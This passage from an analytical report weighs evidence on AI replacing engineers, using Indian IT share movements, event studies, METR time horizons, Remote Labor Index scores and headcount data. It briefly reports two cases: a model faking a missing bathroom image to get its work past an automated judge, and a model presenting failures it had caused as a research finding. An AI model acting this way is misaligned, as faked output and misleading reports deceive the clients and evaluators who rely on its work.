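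Parekh cited outside estimates that the market for AI services would be worth $300 billion to $400 billion a year by 2030. Ankur Rudra, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked what would be left after subtracting the older work that AI makes cheaper. Parekh replied that the expansion looked larger than this "compression", but that Infosys had not published a figure for it. Without one, investors can't tell whether the total will grow. If AI reduced Infosys's other revenue by 10 per cent, its AI revenue would have to grow to about 2.7 times its current size to make up the loss.

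Nilekani also expects companies to build more of their own software and buy less ready-made software, because building it has become so simple. He is confident they will hire firms like Infosys to do the work. But if building is that simple, a client could give the work to a few of its own engineers, perhaps in a global capability centre.

Infosys could also succeed without employing more people. Its finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said that it now charges for results or for the use of agents under some contracts. Revenue from these contracts, like that from fixed-price ones, doesn't depend on the number of engineers. In June, Nilekani told shareholders that "AI will not replace a company like ours", the Free Press Journal reported. He could be right about the company even if AI replaces many of the jobs in it.

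In February, Infosys still planned to recruit 20,000 graduates in each of two financial years. When a UBS analyst asked what the recruits would do on smaller teams, Parekh said they would learn to work both with and without AI tools so that they could judge the code a model produces. That is a sensible way to train the senior engineers of the 2030s, but it would justify 20,000 recruits a year only if the firm expects to need that many people to judge code.

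### If models can do the whole job

The argument that cheaper software will keep engineers in demand fails if a model can do everything an engineer does at a lower cost. Customers may order ten times as much software, but models will write it, so the extra demand will increase how much computing customers buy without creating work for engineers.

The argument from slow adoption holds up because it doesn't depend on any weakness in the models. A large bank would take years to adopt even a perfect substitute for an engineer. But Bengio already accepts this, so the argument affects when his prediction comes true and gives no reason to think it false. A ten-year delay may be all that matters to a 55-year-old engineer, but a student choosing a degree needs to know whether demand will last longer than that.

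Old systems are a more complicated case. Some responsibility would stay with people as long as clients or the law required it, though probably with fewer of them. The undocumented knowledge that now protects engineers is less secure, because Infosys is trying to write it down. Nilekani told investors that no tool could supply a company's context, and that people had to make employees' implicit knowledge explicit. Infosys is building maps of its clients' systems for this purpose. It lets clients keep the maps, so once a client has a good one, the client's AI agents can read it too.

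## What the fall in Indian IT shares shows

In New Delhi, Bengio supported his warning about engineers mainly by citing the fall in Indian IT shares two weeks earlier. The fall was large, and news about AI very probably set it off. But a share price depends on the profits investors expect, and an IT services firm can earn less while employing the same number of engineers, or more while employing fewer.

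### The sell-off of 4 February

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's AI agent for office work. It runs on the user's computer and can, for instance, turn screenshots into an expenses spreadsheet. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 and added 11 plug-ins on Friday 30 January. Each plug-in gives the agent the instructions and data connections it needs for a particular job. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) mentioned jobs such as financial analysis, legal review and preparing for sales meetings.

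American investors reacted the following Tuesday. *SaaSpocalypse Explained* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6 per cent in a day, and that software, financial and asset-management companies lost about $285 billion in market value. The New York-listed shares of Infosys and Wipro fell by 5.6 and 4.8 per cent respectively, according to *Anthropic AI tool* (Mudgill, 2026).

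Indian IT shares also fell when trading opened in Mumbai on Wednesday 4 February. *Nifty IT*, the index of ten large Indian IT companies, closed 5.87 per cent lower at 36,345.65, with Infosys down 7.26 per cent and TCS down 7.01 per cent (Business Standard, *Quick Wrap*, 2026). It was the index's worst day since March 2020.

Other reports give different figures because journalists wrote at different hours. *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%* (Kumar M and Tandon, 2026), a Reuters report, put the index's fall at 6.3 per cent, and Outlook Business put it at 6.84 per cent at noon. *Indian IT Stocks Plunge as AI Disruption Fears Spread* (Dutta, 2026) put Infosys's fall at 7.4 per cent at 9.30 in the morning. The index recovered a little in the afternoon, although TCS kept falling.

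### Which release Bengio meant

Press reports linked the fall to a legal plug-in, which makes it fairly clear that Bengio meant the Cowork release. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on Thursday 5 February, so it can't explain a fall on the Wednesday. Bengio may still have conflated the two releases, because Indian IT shares had another very bad day on 12 February, before he spoke.

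The difference matters because Bengio's warning was about more capable models. A plug-in makes a model's existing abilities easier to apply to one kind of work, but doesn't add to them. None of the 11 plug-ins was for software engineering, and the closest was for product management. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* recommends them especially for sales, legal work and financial analysis. According to Chowdhry's *Anthropic* (2026), the company added an engineering plug-in only in late February.

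Ambrish Shah, an analyst at the brokerage Systematix, gave Reuters a possible reason for investors to sell Infosys. He said companies using Claude for coding might need smaller teams from their suppliers, which would reduce billable hours and margins. He also thought Claude threatened the entry-level engineers who do routine development and testing. This is close to Bengio's argument. But Claude Code had been on sale since May 2025, so investors could already have known for months most of what they learned about coding from the plug-ins.

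Indian investors may have reacted more to American share prices than to the plug-ins. Nifty IT rose 1.41 per cent on Tuesday 3 February, when the plug-ins had already been public for four days.

### Profits, share prices and jobs

In theory, a share is worth all the cash its owner will ever receive from the company, with later payments counting for less. If profits grow at a steady rate and the company pays them all out, the sum simplifies to:

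value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the annual return that investors demand for waiting and for taking a risk. Suppose a firm will earn $100 million next year, investors demand 11 per cent, and they expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year for ever. The firm is worth $1,667 million. If they cut the growth forecast to 4.6 per cent, its value drops by about 6 per cent, roughly what Nifty IT lost on 4 February. So investors could have caused that fall while still expecting profits to grow for ever, only slightly more slowly. Keeping the growth forecast at 5 per cent and raising the discount rate to 11.4 per cent would produce the same drop.

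In this example, 57 per cent of the firm's value comes from profits it will make after the tenth year. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) puts the share at about three quarters for OpenAI, whose hoped-for profits lie further ahead. Investors might therefore value a company less in 2026 because of something they expect in the late 2030s, so a fall in its share price is very weak evidence of when AI will reduce its profits.

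The fall in share prices is even weaker evidence about jobs, because shareholders can gain when a firm cuts engineers and lose when it keeps them all. Take a firm with 1,000 engineers who, as in the earlier example, each bring in $43,200 a year and cost $30,000, for a total profit of $13.2 million. If clients demand 10 per cent off because they have heard that AI makes software cheaper, and the firm keeps all its engineers, profit falls by a third to $8.9 million. If the firm instead charges fixed prices and uses AI to do the same work with 800 engineers, profit rises by 14 per cent to $15 million, even after it spends $2 million on the AI and gives its clients 5 per cent off.

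Some American evidence supports the second pattern. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the share prices of 1,784 listed companies moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents. Job postings later grew more slowly at companies whose shares did better when agent use grew faster. Each standard deviation of this measure was associated with 2.1 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months. The paper also cites research by Eisfeldt and others, who found that companies with workforces more exposed to generative AI gained in value after ChatGPT's release and cut their postings for the exposed occupations.

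When an IT services firm bills by time, a fall in engineers' hours also cuts its revenue, so bad news for staff and bad news for shareholders are more likely to coincide. Shah described this effect in the remark about billable hours. The February fall is therefore some evidence that investors expected less work for engineers, but they could also have sold if they expected only lower prices for the firms' services.

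### A simple event study

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much of a share's movement on a given day came from news about the company itself. They subtract the movement they would have expected from the market as a whole:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α is the share's usual daily drift. A full study estimates both from earlier prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), for example, uses a period from about 120 to 20 trading days before the event.

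For 4 February, the actual return on Nifty IT was −5.87 per cent, and the market return, on the Nifty 50 index of large Indian companies, was +0.19 per cent. The simplest assumption is that α is zero and β is 1. The expected return is then +0.19 per cent and the abnormal return −6.06 per cent. An error in β hardly matters because the market barely moved, but the choice of market matters more:

| Assumption | Expected return | Abnormal return |
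|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | +0.10% | −5.97% |
| β = 1 | +0.19% | −6.06% |
| β = 1.5 | +0.29% | −6.16% |
| β = 1, IT shares removed from the Nifty 50 | +0.86% | −6.73% |
| β = 1, and Nifty IT also follows the previous night's US Nasdaq index one for one | −1.24% | −4.63% |

The Nifty 50 includes Infosys, TCS and other IT firms, so their fall also lowered the benchmark. The fourth row adjusts for this, assuming that IT makes up a tenth of the index. Informist's *India Stocks Review Tad up IT cos face rout* (2026) reports that 38 of the 50 shares rose that day. But a recent trade deal between India and the United States was supporting the market, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Benchmarks End Flat After Volatile Session, IT Rout Caps Gains* (2026), so some of the gap between IT and other shares may reflect good news for the others.

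The last row adjusts for the overnight sell-off in America, where the Nasdaq had fallen 1.43 per cent. It probably subtracts too much, since the plug-ins had helped cause that sell-off. Ignoring the sell-off would overstate the plug-ins' effect, because US software shares had other troubles. Outlook Business reports that an index of them had already lost about 15 per cent in January, its worst month since October 2008.

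The fall is also smaller when measured over two days. Nifty IT rose 1.41 per cent on Tuesday before falling on Wednesday, for a combined loss of 4.5 per cent. Whether to include Tuesday depends on when Indian investors took in the news, which nobody can observe directly.

On any of these assumptions, Indian IT shares fell by 4 to 7 per cent more than the market can explain, so Bengio's claim that investors had begun to worry is sound. An event study can't establish what worried them, however, and other news can always fall on the same date, so researchers prefer to average over many events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models. Over the three days around each release, the shares with the most positive exposure to AI beat those with the least positive exposure by an average of 1.1 per cent. Indian IT shares reacted far more strongly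 to a set of plug-ins that Anthropic had presented as a fairly minor update.

### From February to December

On 12 February Nifty IT lost another 5.51 per cent while the Nifty 50 lost 0.57 per cent, according to DSIJ's *Nifty 50 Falls 0.57%, Snaps 4-Day Rally* (2026). If β is 1, the abnormal return was about −4.9 per cent. BasisPoint Insight's *IT Rout Drags Benchmarks Lower Amid AI Fears* (2026) blamed both AI and fading hopes of a cut in American interest rates, which would affect the discount rate. Every sector fell the next day, so we can learn less about IT from that day's loss.

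By 24 February the index had lost about 21 per cent that month, and its ten companies had lost $68.5 billion in value. *Markets Take A Fresh AI Hit* (Ethiraj, 2026) mentioned another trigger, a 7,000-word "what-if" report by Citrini Research about the damage AI might do.

Another came from Anthropic, which had said that Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. This was much closer to engineers' work than the Cowork plug-ins. Gong found that over the three trading days around 24 February, shares in eight companies that supply or maintain such systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, fell 6.4 per cent relative to a group of other software companies. But shares in 16 banks, insurers and other financial companies, which might save money from cheaper modernisation, also fell, by 2.6 per cent on the same measure. Some of the selling was probably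 indiscriminate, and Gong calls the study exploratory.

The figures below show the index's later path. The June figure is worked back from percentages in Business Standard's *Nifty IT rebounds 21% in over 4 months* (2026), and those for 30 September and 22 October come from EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026).

| Close on | Nifty IT | Change since 3 February |
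|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 38,612 | |
| 4 February | 36,346 | −6% |
| 30 June | about 26,400 | −32% |
| 30 September | 27,705 | −28% |
| 22 October | 32,081 | −17% |
| 4 December | 30,926 | −20% |

Business Today's *IT shares* (2026) reported that the index rose by 629 points to 31,555 on the morning of Monday 7 December. It was still 18 per cent below its level before the sell-off.

The events of February, and perhaps AI in general, do not account for all of this loss. Nifty IT had lagged the market for a year before the plug-ins appeared. Over the three years to 30 September it lost money while the Nifty 50 returned 6 per cent a year, according to EconoTimes' *India's Nifty IT and FMCG Indexes Post Three-Year Losses* (2026).

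Indian IT shares rebounded in October partly because Wipro and Tech Mahindra reported better revenue than analysts had forecast, and partly because some investors thought the shares had become cheap. Shibani Kurian, a fund manager at Kotak Mahindra AMC, told Business Standard that investors had also stopped expecting AI to eliminate the industry.

Investors have also begun to buy Indian IT shares when AI shares fall, which traders call the "reverse AI trade". On 4 December HCLTech rose 3.8 per cent while Nasdaq futures fell sharply, as Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, Nifty IT had fallen by more than 1 per cent while AI shares recovered, according to Moneycontrol's *IT Stock* (2026). This makes some sense, because a company threatened by AI looks safer when people lose faith in AI. But some buyers only want to balance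 the AI shares they already own, and their purchases are not evidence about whether a model can do an engineer's job.

### Did investors overreact?

Many analysts thought so in February. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush argued that large organisations could not switch their ingrained ways of working to new AI tools overnight. The research company Gartner called predictions of the death of business software "premature", because the plug-ins could disrupt individual tasks but not replace the systems that run a company's critical operations. Nolan reported these as comments about software companies, but the argument applies at least as well to Infosys's clients.

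Noshir Kaka, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, defended the Indian firms. He told Ethiraj that people had predicted the industry's decline after the year-2000 computer problem, when ready-made online software arrived, and with the shift to digital services, and that it had grown each time. He admitted that AI was reducing some existing work, but said the industry's annual revenue could reach $650 billion to $750 billion by 2035, from about $315 billion now, if the firms changed fast enough.

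Anyone who bought the index at the close on 4 February, believing that the sellers had panicked, had lost 27 per cent by the end of June and was still down 15 per cent on 4 December, before dividends. That is some evidence against the analysts, but December's price also reflects only opinion about future profits. The firms' results are a better test, and so far they support neither extreme. The brokerage Choice Broking, quoted in Business Standard, estimates that the largest firms grew by about 1.1 per cent in the latest quarter and mid-sized ones by 5.4 per cent. Kaka's forecast requires the whole industry to grow by 8 to 10 per cent a year, about twice the largest firms' annualised pace, but an industry that AI was about to wipe out would hardly be growing at all.

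Investors' judgement that these companies were worth less than in January has therefore held up for ten months, but the worst fears of February look exaggerated. Prateek Negudkar, a fund manager at Shriram AMC, said in late November that earnings growth might remain under pressure for another 12 to 18 months, according to Business Today's *Is it time to pare exposure to IT stocks?* (2026).

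## How much of an engineer's work AI can do

Investors were guessing at how AI could affect engineering work. Researchers have tried to measure the effect, mostly for software engineers. Bengio evidently meant software engineers, since his example was the share prices of IT companies.

A software engineer finds out what the client needs, designs a program, writes it, tests it, maintains old systems and answers for the result. As of December 2026, the best models write code very well and do a good deal of testing. They are weaker at working out what a client wants and at judging whether a design is good. There is little evidence on how well they maintain old systems, and no benchmark can measure responsibility for the result.

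### Writing code

Bengio's five-year estimate rests on METR's measure of the length of software tasks a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, first do most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to predict the model's success rate from the time a person needs for a task. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

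GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The half-hour that Bengio quoted the following January was therefore probably from METR's stricter 80 per cent curve. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the best models had reached 16 hours by then, the horizon had doubled about every three months since GPT-5, more than twice as fast as Bengio assumed. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, but METR has too few hard tasks to measure their horizons. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those.

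A 50 per cent success rate is a long way from reliability. In simplified form, METR's curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long, which makes k about 0.86. The curve then gives:

| Success rate the employer needs | Longest task, in human working time |
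|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the table shows why one employer might find a model useful while another finds the same model too unreliable.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks it always completes can hand those over entirely, even though its overall success rate is only about 50%.

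METR's tasks are easier for AI than most office work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The contractors also start each task without prior context, like new hires. An engineer who has looked after a bank's payment system for five years has an advantage over the model that a fresher lacks. She would finish a comparable task in that system much faster than a contractor, so a 16-hour horizon represents less than 16 hours of her work.

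Models do surprisingly well on longer tasks with exact specifications. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of MirrorCode, a benchmark of such tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the brief. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The $25-an-hour engineer in the earlier example would cost roughly the same over those 19 days.

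Scores on published tests can overstate the models' ability, though. Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations to AI companies, extended GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, with tasks that the models had not seen. Five leading models scored between 13 and 27 points lower on Mercor's version. The new tasks may be harder, and Mercor has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough. Still, a gap that large is a reason to prefer tests whose contents stay private.

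### Whole projects for paying clients

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is mostly private and uses work that clients paid for. The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers, mainly on Upwork. Each of the 240 projects has the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were far larger, so the averages are 28.9 hours and $633.

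An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94 per cent of the time. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass, so an almost finished project does not count.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six of them. Evaluators found corrupted or empty files in 18 per cent of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36 per cent. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

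Scores have risen very quickly since then. The middle rows below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

| Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
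| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 did about 99 of the 240 projects to a professional standard, roughly 16 times as many as the best agent 13 months earlier. Better equipment accounts for part of the rise. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and had a second agent criticise the first one's work until it improved. An employer would presumably do the same, so the later scores are more realistic.

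Fable 5.2 earned its score at a high effort setting, where it thinks for longer and costs more. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found it less effective at the medium and low settings. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project. The average human price was $633, so a $150 attempt breaks even at a success rate of about 24 per cent, not counting the cost of checking the work. Fable 5's success rate was below that, but Fable 5.2 would do better than break even if it cost the same.

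The index covers only some engineering work. Its projects include computer-aided design, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the parts of a program that users don't see, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser. They also excluded projects that require contact with the client or teamwork. Maintaining a bank's payment system is back-end work that a team does for a client, so the index omits most of what Infosys sells.

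Given this omission, 41.3 per cent is probably too low for self-contained programming. Models are better at code than at drawings and video, and even the weak agents of 2025 could write acceptable code for interactive charts. The figure could easily be too high for a project that depends on months of meetings with a client.

### Testing and checking

Software testing is a typical first job for an Indian graduate. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can install and test software, troubleshoot what it sees on the screen, and check that every feature of a website works. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. Such a model can follow a test plan through a website, at least most of the time.

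Deciding whether work is good enough has proved harder. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own output, so it added the critic. It also built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted the judge until it matched their verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had accepted 6.3 per cent and 8.3 per cent respectively. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge could not reliably operate the software.

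Tests make code relatively easy to check, but someone has to think of them first. If a bank has an unwritten rule about refunds on public holidays, an AI agent can write a program that breaks the rule, along with an extensive set of tests that don't cover it.

### Finding out what is needed, and designing it

Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, interactive data tools and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

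*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so the figure does not measure how much of the job they did. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

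Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general ranking of AI models.

This is a strict test. Few new employees would get everything right on the first attempt without asking a question, and an employer would normally let a model revise its work. Epoch's staff also aren't typical engineers. But a detail from October is as informative as the scores. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one go, and Epoch now partly automates that work, so AI can take over a task within a month or two even after people have done it for years.

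Feedback makes a large difference. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, asked it to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into an enjoyable website. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the first version as accurate but joyless and the second as childish. He thought the finished site would have taken people months. The model made each correction in minutes, but it hadn't identified either problem by itself.

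When a client asks for one thing but needs another, the engineer who decides what the program should do has to notice. On Mollick's evidence, that engineer is still needed in late 2026, but for a much smaller part of the working week.

### Old systems and responsibility

Nilekani's argument about old systems is harder to test, because few companies will let researchers experiment on a working mainframe. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 had migrated a 50-million-line program in a day, and that the job would have taken a team two months. Only months earlier, the models Infosys was using could not take in Hertz's three million lines at once.

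The comparison is encouraging for the models but not quite fair. Anthropic's example was in Ruby, a language from the 1990s that many programmers still use. Engineers can also check a migration by comparing the new version's behavior with the old one's, which should match, but they have no such check when adding a feature to an undocumented system.

Models can discover some undocumented facts. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small programmable keyboard into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions for doing this. The model learned how to operate the keys and knob from the code of the keyboard's two control apps, then produced six games that ran first time. A keyboard is much simpler than a bank's software, but a lack of documentation protects engineers only when the missing information isn't in the code either.

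As for answering for the result, better models don't change who signs the contract, but more of that person's work will consist of checking.

### Trials with real engineers

Benchmarks mostly test models working alone. A controlled trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it measures augmentation.

In the most famous of these trials, in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and collected 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The AI tools slowed them down by 19 per cent, a result still repeated in summaries such as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers had expected to be 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed they had been 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which engineers estimate their own productivity.

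A larger set of experiments had the opposite result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the IT services firm Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a randomly selected group of these developers an AI assistant that suggests code. Those with the assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. The two results are compatible, because a junior engineer in a large company has much more to learn from a mediocre assistant than an expert working in familiar code does.

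Both used tools that are now badly out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

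Firm numbers are hard to get because the trial with the cleanest design tested tools that few engineers would choose today, and better tools make such trials harder to run. The 19 per cent slowdown applies to early 2025 and isn't good evidence about Fable 5.2. But the follow-up doesn't support claims that AI had made experienced engineers several times more productive by early 2026.

### AI laboratories and their own engineers

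The companies that build the models have handed over the most coding to AI. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and instead edited what the model wrote. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

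Opponents of Bengio's view can fairly point out that frontier AI companies still employ engineers. If their whole job were writing code, these engineers would already be gone. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. An engineer whose coding is automated still has many of the other tasks to do.

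But an AI laboratory is an unusual employer. It has more ideas for experiments than it can try and competes with rivals that move just as fast, so an engineer who gets twice as much done is worth more to it than before. A company that pays to maintain an old reservations system wants it to keep running, preferably for less money. The laboratories' experience shows that engineers can remain useful after AI takes over writing the code, but it is very little evidence of how many engineers a client of TCS will want to pay for.

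### Jagged capability

Bengio's word "jagged" describes these results well. On the Remote Labor Index, models that could do a hard task could not always do an easier one, although a person generally can. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. They could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming that would take a person hours.

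Models also differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on the 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still called it "bad at software engineering". The writers of the newsletter Latent Space had earlier concluded that GPT-6 Astra was a fully capable AI engineer, after trying it on every practical task they could think of. People who use these models for a living can disagree that much because they give them different work.

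AI's uneven abilities weaken Bengio's argument at one point. He gets his date by extending METR's curve, which mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear answers, so the curve does not show when engineers will become unnecessary.

Jaggedness protects the number of jobs much less, since a team that hands most of its coding and testing to AI needs fewer people even if models never improve at the other tasks. The gaps may also close. Mollick writes that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which people complained about most in earlier models.

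According to Rediff, Bengio argued at the summit that AI might already have some dangerous capabilities while remaining very weak in other ways. Similarly, an employer can recruit fewer engineers long before a model matches an engineer at everything.

### Civil, mechanical and electrical engineering

Very little of this evidence concerns people who design bridges, engines or power systems. The Remote Labor Index comes closest. Mazeika and colleagues advertised for freelancers in mechanical engineering, among other fields, and the finished index includes computer-aided design and architecture.

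Fable 5 handled such work better than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept its results on two design projects as finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but evaluators found fault with the prongs that hold the stone. The other client wanted a measured floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5.2 scores far higher overall, but that score doesn't show how much it has improved at design. The test by Kan and colleagues includes chip and hardware design, which are closer to electrical engineering but don't resemble planning a substation.

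AI is likely to progress more slowly in these fields. A software agent can run its program a thousand times in an afternoon and learn from each failure, which isn't possible with a bridge. Models can also learn from the enormous amount of code that programmers have published, whereas manufacturers tend to keep their designs private. Someone also has to visit the site, and in many countries a registered engineer must certify that a structure is safe.

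Bengio's claim on a podcast was about work people can do behind a keyboard, which includes a civil engineer's drawings and calculations but not site visits. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though starting from very different levels, so AI's ability to do a civil engineer's office work may be only some years behind its ability to do software work. The evidence for his New Delhi warning is much stronger for engineers who test banking software than for those who inspect bridges.

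## What has happened to engineers' jobs in India

In the year to March 2026 India's IT industry took on more people, but its largest firms hardly grew, and they now recruit far fewer graduates than in 2022. The Economist (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August in *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence*, adding that AI was making life harder for many graduates.

Most of the fall in graduate recruitment came before AI could do much of a graduate's work, so AI can't be the main cause of that part. But it may help explain why recruitment has not recovered.

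### The four largest firms

The annual results of TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro show a hiring boom that ended in 2023. The headcounts below are for 31 March, and the revenue is for the financial year ending that day. Wipro's revenue covers only its IT services business.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 592,000 | 615,000 | 602,000 | 608,000 |
| Infosys | 314,000 | 343,000 | 317,000 | 324,000 |
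| HCLTech | 209,000 | 226,000 | 227,000 | 223,000 |
| Wipro | 243,000 | 257,000 | 234,000 | 233,000 |
| All four | 1,358,000 | 1,441,000 | 1,380,000 | 1,388,000 |
| Combined revenue | $63.9bn | $69.9bn | $71.7bn | $73.8bn |
| Revenue per employee | $47,000 | $48,500 | $52,000 | $53,200 |

The four firms lost about 61,000 employees in the year to March 2024, while their revenue kept growing. Revenue per employee therefore rose by nearly 10 per cent in two years. AI may have contributed, but a firm also earns more per engineer when fewer engineers sit idle between projects. If the engineer in the earlier example billed 86 per cent of working hours to clients instead of 80 per cent, revenue per engineer would rise by 7.5 per cent without anyone working faster.

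In the next financial year, the large firms almost stopped adding staff. The top six added 3,847 people between April and June 2025, which The Wire's *What AI means for your career* describes as a 72 per cent drop from the previous quarter. Over the first nine months of that financial year, India's top IT firms added 17 employees between them, according to an Economic Times figure cited by Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

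That figure of 17 is the net result of large increases and decreases. TCS's headcount fell from 607,979 in March 2025 to 584,519 in March 2026, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026), so its competitors were probably still growing. The figure also subtracts departures from hires, so it doesn't show how many people the firms recruited. TCS recruited about 42,000 freshers in the year to March 2025, but its headcount rose by only 6,400 because so many other employees left.

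The industry as a whole did better. Ethiraj reported that in February its trade association, Nasscom, estimated that revenue would grow by 6.1 per cent in the year to March 2026 and that headcount had risen by 2.3 per cent. That is roughly 135,000 extra jobs in a workforce of about six million. On these estimates, revenue per worker rose by about 3.7 per cent.

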